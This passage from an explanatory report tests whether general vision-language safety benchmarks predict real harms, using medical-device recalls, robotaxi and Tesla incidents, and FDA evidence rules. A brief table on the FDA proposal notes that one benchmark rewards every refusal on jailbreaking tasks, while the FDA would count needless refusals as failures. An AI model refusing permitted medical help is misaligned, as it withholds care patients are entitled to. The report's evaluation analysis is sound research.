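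Older devices have had more time to develop problems, but Lee and colleagues divided devices only into those cleared before 2020 and those cleared later. A device with almost five years on the market therefore counted the same as one with a few months. Ren and colleagues accounted for age better by modelling the time to recall.

The association is a reason to monitor devices more closely when they have no reported study. It does not prove that a study would have prevented their recalls, and a company may have done one without describing it in the public summary. *PROACTIVE-AI* also found that the number of patients in clinical trials helped its tool predict recalls, but it uses Lee and colleagues' dataset and so adds little independent support. None of this research looked at benchmark scores.

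Ren and colleagues also report that devices with recorded usage problems had a higher risk of recall, with a hazard ratio of 3.33 (0.97 to 10.71). This finding and Chen and colleagues' attribution of 1% of recalls to use error could both be true, because a device can have reports of misuse and be recalled for some other reason. Some of the problem records are European notices in which manufacturers announce corrections, so the same fault could lead to both the notice and the US recall.

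### Six imaging failures

The six cases below come from recall notices, regulators' warnings and adverse event reports. Each has a coverage class based on how the failure compares with what general suites test. The cases illustrate different kinds of fault and are not a representative sample.

Only one appears to be a model error. A 2025 report to the FDA alleged that Sonio Detect, AI software for prenatal ultrasound, labelled fetal structures as the wrong body parts. The report does not mention patient harm, and Samsung Medison, the product's owner, told Reuters that it does not indicate a safety issue. If the allegation is correct, this failure is *related to something measured*. General suites test whether a model can identify and locate objects in ordinary pictures, but they do not test this on fetal anatomy. The nodules that software missed in the Stockholm study belong in the same class.

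In a more serious case involving HeartFlow's software, a patient received a negative result in January 2019, later developed severe chest pain and needed an urgent heart procedure. According to Babic and colleagues, the company reported an injury but, after investigating, blamed a human analyst's mistake. On that account, the failure was *not a property of the model*. If the algorithm had been at fault, the failure would have been *unmeasured*, because general suites do not test estimates of blood flow.

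Surgical Theater recalled its SuRgical Planner in September 2025 because the software could misalign overlaid images. According to RecallCheck's *SuRgical Planner (SRP), software version SRP.7.12.0, imaging processing radiological system*, large rotations during image fusion triggered the fault. The misaligned images could mislead a surgeon, much as a wrong reading of a scan could. But the notice describes an ordinary software fault and does not mention AI, so this failure too was not a property of the model.

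Iversen (2026), in *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall*, reports that GE HealthCare's recall of its Centricity Universal Viewer involved a flaw that could expose users' login details. The flaw was in the program that displays the images. MultiTrust-X tests whether a model repeats passwords, but even a model with a perfect privacy score would not have prevented this failure.

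The fifth case concerns labelling. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA hits RadLogics with warning letter*, the FDA had cleared RadLogics' AlphaPoint to help professionals review chest CT images, but the company promoted it as software that detects abnormalities. The FDA objected because these claims went beyond the clearance, which would have been a violation however accurate the software was, so this problem was also not a property of the model.

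The last problem is a workflow fault. AuntMinnie's *FDA says AI doesn't exclude LVO cases from radiologist review* describes a warning about software that looks for blockages in the brain's large arteries, a common cause of stroke. The software is meant to move suspected cases up the queue, but the FDA was concerned that some clinicians might not know this and treat the absence of an alert as a clear scan. That reliance arises from how clinicians use the software rather than from the model itself, but it makes any finding the model misses more dangerous. A benchmark could estimate how often the software misses a blockage, but not how often a radiologist would then skip reviewing the scan.

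### Systems outside the records

Most devices in these records are not VLMs, so even complete reports would provide little evidence on whether VLM safety scores predict harm. That may change as companies introduce software that writes radiology reports. Aidoc's tool for drafting chest X-ray reports received a "breakthrough" designation in June, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). A company announcement in November, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), reports the same designation for a tool built on a foundation model. The designation does not permit a company to sell a device, so it does not mean that either tool has a record of routine use.

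General chatbots that clinicians use informally are largely absent from the records because mandatory reporting covers legally marketed medical devices, and a general chatbot is usually not one. If a doctor uploads a scan to a chatbot and gets a wrong answer, the developer generally has no duty to file a device report and may never learn of the error.

Evidence about these assistants comes mainly from studies, which can count uses as well as failures. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a review of 1,469 visits to Kenyan primary-care clinics that used a language model. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes. In another 118 visits, the model's advice fully removed an existing risk. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment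 failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events that researchers attributed to the model. These studies concern primary care, not interpreting scans, but unlike MAUDE, they could measure how often the model gave harmful advice, how often clinicians kept it, and whether patients did worse.

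## What goes wrong with automated vehicles on the road?

Automated vehicles have failed at every stage of driving, from detecting a hazard to responding after a crash. In some of the failures US authorities have documented, the vehicle detected the hazard and then did the wrong thing. Even so, Waymo's driverless cars appear to crash much less often per mile than human drivers. Investigators have not traced any of the failures described here to a VLM, so these records provide little direct evidence about whether a VLM's safety scores predict crashes.

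### Which crashes companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has collected crash reports from named manufacturers and operators since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving within set limits. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over.

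According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company must report a crash if the system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of it and the crash had one of these consequences:

| Consequence | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital | Report | Report |
| The crash involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report | Report |
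| An airbag deployed | Report | Report |
| A vehicle needed towing | Report | No report |
| Only property damage, above a threshold | Report | No report |

Under the latest amendment, which took effect in June 2025, companies must report the most severe crashes within five days and the rest monthly. The amendment also added the property damage threshold and ended most duplicate reports of the same crash. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports objects to the exemption for Level 2 crashes whose only listed consequence is a tow. NHTSA has since applied to extend the reporting requirement (*Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*).

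As with medical devices, the number of reports does not show how safe a system is, because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Enrico reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) that crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled while the rate per mile fell. Counts also depend on which crashes a company learns about. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them.

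Reports also include crashes that the automated vehicle did not cause. In Miami Beach in July, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a stationary Waymo. Waymo had to report the crash because the cyclist went to hospital, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

The order does not cover the many failures that don't involve a crash. A robotaxi can pass a stopped school bus or drive into a construction zone without hitting anything. It can also block an ambulance, a problem that the US Department of Transportation urged developers to fix, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

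### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage, so its crash rate can be calculated. The table compares the company's own figures, from Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), with those of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The IIHS figures come from TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

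| Study | Miles driven by Waymo | Crashes per million miles, Waymo | Crashes per million miles, humans | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, injury crashes only | 271 million | about 0.7 | about 3.8 | 82% |
| IIHS | about 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |

Waymo reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 and Waymo had about 185. The rates in the first row are calculated from these estimates.

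The IIHS rates imply about 64 Waymo crashes, compared with 203 for human drivers. If the human rate is correct, the true reduction is probably between 61% and 76%, allowing for chance variation in the Waymo count. In a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Waymo researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

One objection to these comparisons is that Waymo chose the method for its own figures. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, advises caution about them on methodological grounds. The independent study also found a large reduction, which partly answers this objection.

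Another problem is that many robotaxis are empty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person, so empty miles lower Waymo's injury rate without making its driving any better. But empty miles cannot explain the results for people outside the car, and Loupia reports that the gap between Waymo and human drivers was larger for pedestrians and cyclists.

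The human crash rate is also uncertain. Many minor crashes are never reported to the police, so unless researchers correct for them, human drivers can look safer than they are and Waymo's advantage can look smaller than it is.

Finally, an average applies only to the places and conditions the company operates in. Waymo keeps its cars out of some conditions they handle badly, as it did this year with flood-prone roads. Results also vary between cities, and CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception to the IIHS result.

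The evidence is fairly strong that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the streets where they operate. This evidence does not apply to other companies' systems, and deaths are too rare to compare in the same way.

### How much testing can rule out a rare failure?

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a flawless run would happen only 5% of the time:

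(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, it would have to drive

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. Waymo's 271 million miles are close to that figure, but the calculation requires that no deaths count against the fleet. In August a man in Dallas died after another car hit him and he then struck a Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Whether his death counts depends on whether the measure is involvement or cause. If one death counts, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the required distance rises to about 435 million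 miles.

The calculation also assumes the system stays the same, but Waymo updates its software regularly. One version, which caused the school bus failures described below, was in use for about 11 weeks in 2025. In an investigation document from that October, NHTSA put Waymo's mileage at about two million miles a week, so that version drove at most about 22 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound would be 13.6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 12 times the human rate.

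Measuring the rate of more common events takes much less driving. If human drivers have 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet could show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than that by driving about 800,000 miles without one. This is why Waymo's mileage can support a claim about injuries but not yet one about deaths.

MultiTrust-X has about 23,000 items. If a model answered all of them correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 3/23,000, or about 1.3 in 10,000. If each item were equivalent to a mile of driving, which it is not, and each failure to a death, that bound would allow about 13,000 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly 12,000 times the death rate for human drivers.

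Even the bound of 1.3 in 10,000 would apply only if the test items were a random sample of real use, which they are not. A suite is therefore unsuitable for estimating a failure rate, but it can be better for finding faults, because a deliberately difficult item may reveal a weakness that would take millions of miles to appear on the road.

### A pedestrian under a Cruise car

A driving system can fail at perception, prediction or planning. Some systems can ask a remote worker for help. After a crash, the system has to recognise what has happened and respond safely, and the company has to report the crash accurately.

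In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran into her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise gave this explanation in a recall report the following month.

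The human driver caused the first collision, but the dragging resulted from a perception error and an unsafe response to it. A test that ended at impact would have missed the dragging.

Cruise left the dragging out of its first crash report to NHTSA. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that October. In 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

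### Stopped school buses

US drivers generally must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars began passing such buses after a software release in August 2025, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had also designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. After stopping for a school bus, a car sometimes drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing, because the software calculated that the car was blocking the bus. The failure began with prediction and led to a bad planning decision.

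Waymo installed an update on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025 and later recalled them. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The school district in Austin documented 19 school bus safety violations, and one car there drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The problem continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, describes a January 2026 incident in Austin in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also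 passed the bus. If the NTSB's preliminary account is right, the immediate error was the remote worker's.

In November, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found the update inadequate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

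Waymo validated the update before installing it. That validation was much closer to actual driving than a general safety suite is, yet more incidents followed. Some may have had different causes, as the January incident did, so they don't prove that the validation missed the original fault.

### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

In 2021, Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also added software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust had impaired the cameras and to warn the driver. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether this software works.

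In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect that its visibility was impaired, or did not warn the driver until just before the crash. In some other crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The system did not see the road well enough, and it did not detect this in time to warn the driver. A timely warning matters because Level 2 systems depend on the driver taking over. In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system.

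Tesla began developing an improved version in June 2024, seven months after the fatal collision and one day after submitting a crash report on it. According to Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to underreporting. In March, NHTSA moved the investigation to the stage that can lead to a recall, but it has not yet reached a final finding.

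Early accounts of Tesla crashes are not always reliable. In June, a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that self-driving was on, but the NTSB concluded that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to full speed (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). In October, a Tesla reportedly using Full Self-Driving killed a pedestrian in Vallejo, California (Barmann, 2026, *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*). The early reports are not enough to classify that crash.

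### Floods and closed lanes

One of Waymo's 2026 recalls involved a failure of planning rather than perception. In April, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down instead of stopping. Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent solution.

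The other recall concerned construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents. In Phoenix in April, cars did not recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them six times. In the San Francisco Bay Area in May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

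Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury.

California banned Waymo from its freeways from 11 November. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited the repeated entries into construction zones and described a Waymo that tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo also stopped freeway trips elsewhere and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. On the same day, it issued a second recall because its cars did not always stay stopped when police directed them by hand. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its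 robotaxis* reports that Waymo had already installed an update for that problem.

These incidents are compatible with Waymo's low crash rate. A fleet can crash less often than human drivers and still repeatedly make a mistake that most people would avoid, and that mistake won't show up in the crash rate until someone gets hurt.

### Which failures resemble items in a general suite?

The table assigns a coverage class to each of the main failures.

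| Failure | Where it occurred | Coverage class |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise car dragged a pedestrian | Perception and response after the crash | Unmeasured |
| Cruise left the dragging out of its report | Company's conduct | Not a property of the model |
| Waymos passed school buses in autumn 2025 | Prediction and planning | Unmeasured |
| Waymo passed a school bus in January 2026 | Remote assistance | Not a property of the model |
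| Teslas crashed in poor visibility | Perception and driver warnings | Related to something measured |
| Waymo did not stop for floodwater | Planning | Unmeasured |
| Waymos drove past closure signs in Phoenix | Perception | Related to something measured |
| Waymos drove between cones in the Bay Area | Planning, perception or both | Unmeasured, or related if perception failed |

None of the failures belongs in the class "measured by a general suite". The Tesla crashes come closest, because general suites test whether models can interpret unfamiliar or altered pictures. Driving suites such as AutoTrust come closer to measuring what went wrong in those crashes, since they include foggy scenes and questions about whether the model is certain of its answer. But they score written answers about images and don't test whether a warning reaches the driver in time.

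One could reasonably class the flood case as related, because MultiTrust includes some views from vehicles and asks what to do in response. We class it as unmeasured because the car's software had detected the water but set the wrong speed.

These cases are not a random sample, so the table does not show how common each class is. Recalls also tend to involve faults that recur across a fleet, which probably makes one-off errors look rarer than they are.

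### Do the cars contain VLMs?

Some deployed systems use VLMs, but companies disclose little about how. In December 2025, Waymo described a large foundation model that includes a VLM trained using Google's Gemini to interpret rare situations, such as a burning vehicle on the road. Waymo's cars run smaller models derived from the foundation model, so a VLM contributed to their software, but the cars may not contain a complete one. In 2024, Li Auto began offering customers in China driver assistance that combines an end-to-end network with a VLM. Tesla has published too little about FSD's design to establish whether it contains a VLM.

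The official documents on the failures above refer to the driving system as a whole or functions such as prediction. They don't attribute any failure to a VLM, but they also don't give enough detail to rule one out as the cause. For example, the documents for Waymo's school bus recall mention a new prediction method but not the kind of model it used.

Public crash data are unlikely to settle whether safety benchmarks predict failures on the road. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was operating within its intended conditions, and the written account of the crash. Without the version, outside researchers cannot match a crash to a software version, so they cannot compare that software's test scores with its crash record.

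## What evidence do medical regulators rely on?

Medical regulators rely mainly on tests of the finished product in its intended use. The US, the EU and the UK do not require a score on a general safety benchmark or treat one as enough to show that a medical device is safe. A US proposal from August would give benchmarks a formal role for generative AI, but companies would run them on the finished device and choose them to suit its medical task.

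### Three routes to the US market

The route a device takes through the FDA depends on its risk and on whether a similar device is already on sale.

| Route | Devices it covers | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate risk, with a similar device (the "predicate") already on sale | The new device is substantially equivalent to the predicate |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no suitable predicate | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
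| Premarket approval | Highest risk | The same assurance, usually with data from clinical trials |

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them through 510(k), which compares a new device with a predicate device on intended use, technology and performance.

Critics of 510(k) argue that weak evidence can pass from one device to the next. If a device could be two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate and still count as equivalent, then after five such steps the newest device could be ten points less sensitive than the first.

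Testing rules limit this problem for much imaging software. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new category of device and sets "special controls" that later 510(k) devices in that category must also meet. For software that marks possible abnormalities on scans, these controls require accuracy results for the new device itself, so a company cannot rely only on its predicate's results.

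### What an imaging AI submission contains

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks for a description of the device, its user interface and labelling, a risk assessment, an account of the data, and a description of the model and how the company developed it.

A device's intended use determines what the other evidence has to show. Innolitics' *Delivery Date AI* reproduces the FDA record for software that predicts a delivery date from ultrasound images. The software is for women aged 18 or over who are carrying one baby, are between 14 and 37 weeks pregnant, and have no reliable due date. DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, which the FDA cleared in September, has a similarly specific task. According to Imaging Technology News, it looks for nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities in the centre of the chest, and problems in the space around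 the lungs. Broken ribs are not on that list. General suites do not specify a use, so their scores cannot show whether a device is fit for such a narrow one.

The company then measures standalone accuracy by running the software on images that it did not use for training. Federal rules for detection software require these images to represent typical patients and scanners. If the software marks a location, the company must test whether the mark is in the right place.

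Many detection devices also need a reader study. The FDA's public summary for OsteoDetect, software that marks wrist fractures on X-rays, reports both kinds of test and shows clearly how they differ. OsteoDetect is an older system, authorised through De Novo in 2018, and is not a foundation model. In its reader study, 24 clinicians read the same 200 cases with and without the software.

| Who read the X-rays | Fractures found (sensitivity) | Normal wrists correctly cleared (specificity) |
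|---|---|---|
| Software alone, 1,000 images | 92% | 90% |
| Clinicians without the software, 200 cases | 75% | 89% |
| Clinicians with the software, 200 cases | 80% | 91% |

Clinicians found a larger share of fractures with the software than without it, but a smaller share than the software found alone. The two tests used different images, so the 12-point gap between the software alone and clinicians using it is only a rough guide to how much correct advice the clinicians ignored. The standalone result would still have been a poor estimate of how well clinicians perform with the software.

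In reader studies, clinicians know they are in a study and the cases are usually old, so the results do not show whether patients get treatment sooner. Software that only moves urgent scans up the queue usually needs no reader study.

Subgroup results show whether accuracy holds across ages, sexes, scanners and types of disease, but they are often imprecise. If software finds 36 of 40 cancers in one group of patients, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 96%. If it finds 360 of 400, the interval is 87% to 93%. The federal rules therefore require the test images to include enough cases from each important group to estimate the software's accuracy and margin of error for that group.

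Submissions also cover ordinary software faults, cybersecurity and the steps the company has taken to reduce each risk. This information is more relevant to recalls such as the one for misaligned surgical images than any accuracy test is.

A company that expects to update its model can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes and how the company will test them. Citeline's *Full Speed Ahead* explains that this lets a company get approval for future changes as part of its first submission. A plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the new version passes the same accuracy test.

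Outsiders see only a summary of this evidence, and it may not identify the type of model. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* gives the example of Tempus ECG-AF, which analyses heart recordings. Its FDA summary refers generically to "machine learning", although the company has published research on its transformer-based models for such recordings. Researchers who want to compare devices' safety records with the benchmark scores of their underlying models will often not know which model to look up.

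### How strong is this evidence?

Few of these tests measure whether patients do better. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted on the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
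| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial whose main outcome was patients' health | 3 | 0.2% |

Radiology had 1,059 of the devices but only three of the 34 registered trials. Of all the trials, 28 mainly measured accuracy or another indirect outcome, and nine reported results for any subgroup.

The figure of three is probably too low. The researchers found registered trials through links in the FDA's device summaries, which would tend to miss trials that began after clearance. They list no trial conducted only in one country outside the United States, so the Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast screening does not appear to be among the 34, although it used a product with FDA clearance. Two of the failures the paper cites as warnings, Epic's sepsis model and IBM's Watson for Oncology, do not appear to have gone through FDA clearance, though the paper describes Watson as cleared. They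 are better evidence of what can happen when hospitals adopt software without checking it.

Even if the true number were several times higher, trials that measure patients' health would still be very rare. Devices without such trials may still have been tested in other ways. In the recall study by Ren and colleagues, more than half of devices had a reported clinical study before clearance, which can include tests on stored images. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that the FDA also oversees devices in ways that are not public. Their stronger point is that hospitals and patients cannot check for themselves whether most devices improve care.

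According to Medical Device Network, the FDA noted in 2025 that companies test many AI devices on old data or fixed benchmarks, and that these tests are not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing real-world conditions. This criticism applies to medical benchmarks, so it applies at least as strongly to general ones.

Some companies could face less review if the FDA grants a petition to exempt radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage from 510(k) review. The American College of Radiology (2026) commented on the petition in February.

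### Software that drafts radiology reports

Most authorised AI devices make a prediction or mark an image, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025). Software that writes a radiology report is harder to test because a scan can be described in many acceptable ways, and the report can be wrong about something the software wasn't asked to look for.

Two such tools, from Aidoc and Harrison.ai, received breakthrough designations this year. The FDA gives this status to devices that could provide more effective diagnosis or treatment of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. The company gets more contact with FDA staff and faster review, but it must still submit a full application, and the device must meet the same standard of safety and effectiveness as any other. In March the FDA also gave the designation to a patient-facing tool from RecovryAI, according to the Congressional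 Research Service.

Whether the FDA has cleared any generative AI device depends on how the term is defined. The Congressional Research Service writes that the FDA does not appear to have cleared one, and MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 and uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational system that follows a fixed medical protocol, so a definition limited to devices whose medical decisions come from a generative model could exclude it.

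### The FDA's proposal for generative AI

In August the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It sets no policy and does not specify what evidence future submissions will need. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal authority for every approach it discusses. Formal guidance could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

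The proposal judges risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Independence ranges from giving general information, through directing someone to act and acting under supervision, to acting alone. Recommending hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy would be low on both scales. Telling someone whether chest pain needs emergency care would rank much higher, even though the software only provides information. For software that acts alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would carry less risk than ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

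Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a directive answer less directive. The general benchmark AILuminate accepts such disclaimers, so the same answer could pass it and still count as high-risk under the FDA's approach.

Covington points out that the two scales do not determine whether a piece of software is a medical device, how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the levels relate to the FDA's three existing device classes.

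### What the proposal says about benchmarks

Before a device went on sale, the company would test it in two stages, "benchmarking" and "clinical confirmation". The FDA bases the idea loosely on how doctors pass exams and then practise under supervision to qualify.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that benchmarking here means using well-defined, published and reusable tests to measure performance at one point in time. It adds that a company could also design tests for its own device. The company would have to test the product users will see, including its prompts, search tools and safeguards, and "not the foundation model standing alone." Wilson Sonsini concludes that a foundation model's results alone are unlikely to establish that a device built on it is competent.

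Innolitics lists the ten abilities that the FDA suggests testing. The last column is a judgement about which part of MultiTrust-X comes closest.

| Ability | Examples of what to test | Closest part of MultiTrust-X |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Sending too few or too many people for urgent care | None |
| Staying within scope | Resisting manipulation without refusing too much | Jailbreaking |
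| Expressing uncertainty | False confidence where experts disagree | None |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions | None |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early | None |
| Measurement and calculation | Doses by weight, implausible values | None |
| Communication | Clarity, encouraging too much trust | None |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, reworded questions | Unfamiliar and tampered pictures |
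| Performance across groups | Dialect, literacy, demographics | Stereotypes, though not accuracy by group |
| Acting as an agent | Noticing tool errors, asking before irreversible steps | None |

Only three of the ten resemble anything in MultiTrust-X, and even for those three the scoring can conflict. MultiTrust-X rewards every refusal on its jailbreaking tasks, whereas the FDA would count needless refusals as failures. The examples in the list mostly concern advice and conversation, with no obvious counterpart to MultiTrust-X's tests of whether a model can identify what is in a picture. A company making report-drafting software would presumably have to add its own image tests.

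The FDA also warns that a model may have seen a public benchmark's questions in training, that many models may already score near the maximum, and that the questions may not represent real patients. In a 2024 summary of an advisory meeting, it similarly noted that benchmarks allow large-scale comparisons but risk rewarding models that fit one dataset too closely. One remedy under discussion is for independent organisations to hold secret test sets.

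Companies would set pass marks in advance, and the graders would have to be independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer. The same would apply if another language model did the grading. At the 2024 meeting, an FDA scientist described work on automated grading of AI-written radiology impressions, the sections of reports that give the main conclusions.

### Confirming results in clinical use

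Because benchmarks cannot fully capture how people use a device, the FDA describes five ways to confirm the results, from least to most demanding:

- The company runs the device on stored data from real patients.
- The device runs silently during real care, with its outputs hidden from clinicians.
- Trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
- Clinicians judge its outputs on real cases.
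- Researchers follow patients in a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has asked how companies should choose among the methods and justify their choice.

Some of these methods would miss the largest drop in performance that Bean and colleagues found in their UK study, which came between what the chatbot mentioned and what its users concluded. Stored data and a silent run involve no users who act on the output, so neither could detect that drop. Actors could reveal poor questions from the chatbot, but they might describe symptoms more clearly than a worried patient does. The FDA also mentions virtual patients as a possibility and asks how to allow for differences between simulated and real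 data. In the UK study, simulated patients did far better than real people.

The proposal recognises that the right thing to test may be the clinician and the AI together. It also raises the question of whether the comparison should sometimes be with the care a patient would otherwise get, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. A tool that performs worse than a radiologist could still help patients at a clinic without one.

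### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The most contested idea is that the FDA might accept greater uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. The company could rerun the benchmarks on a schedule and after any change to the model. Independent clinicians could review a sample of real outputs, and automatic checks could flag drops in performance as patients or data change.

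Innolitics, which helps companies obtain clearance, supports trading studies before sale for monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted, and that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company. But monitoring finds a fault only after patients have encountered it, and reviewing a sample of outputs is a slow way to find rare errors. If clinicians review 300 outputs and find no dangerous errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, a tool used on a million scans a year would make 10,000 dangerous errors. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 reviews with no dangerous errors.

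Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will make the trade. FDA guidance already allows data collected after a device goes on sale to resolve some uncertainty about its benefits, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option.

Generative devices also raise the problem that another company may control the underlying model and change it. The FDA is considering a voluntary "master file", in which a model's developer would give the agency confidential information that device makers could refer to. According to Innolitics, the file could include the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, known failures in healthcare, benchmark results for different groups and a commitment to give notice of updates. Much of this might come from the developer's system card, so scores from general safety tests could reach the FDA. These scores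 would be background information, because the file would not authorise the model for any medical use and the device maker would still have to test its own product.

### Replies to the proposal

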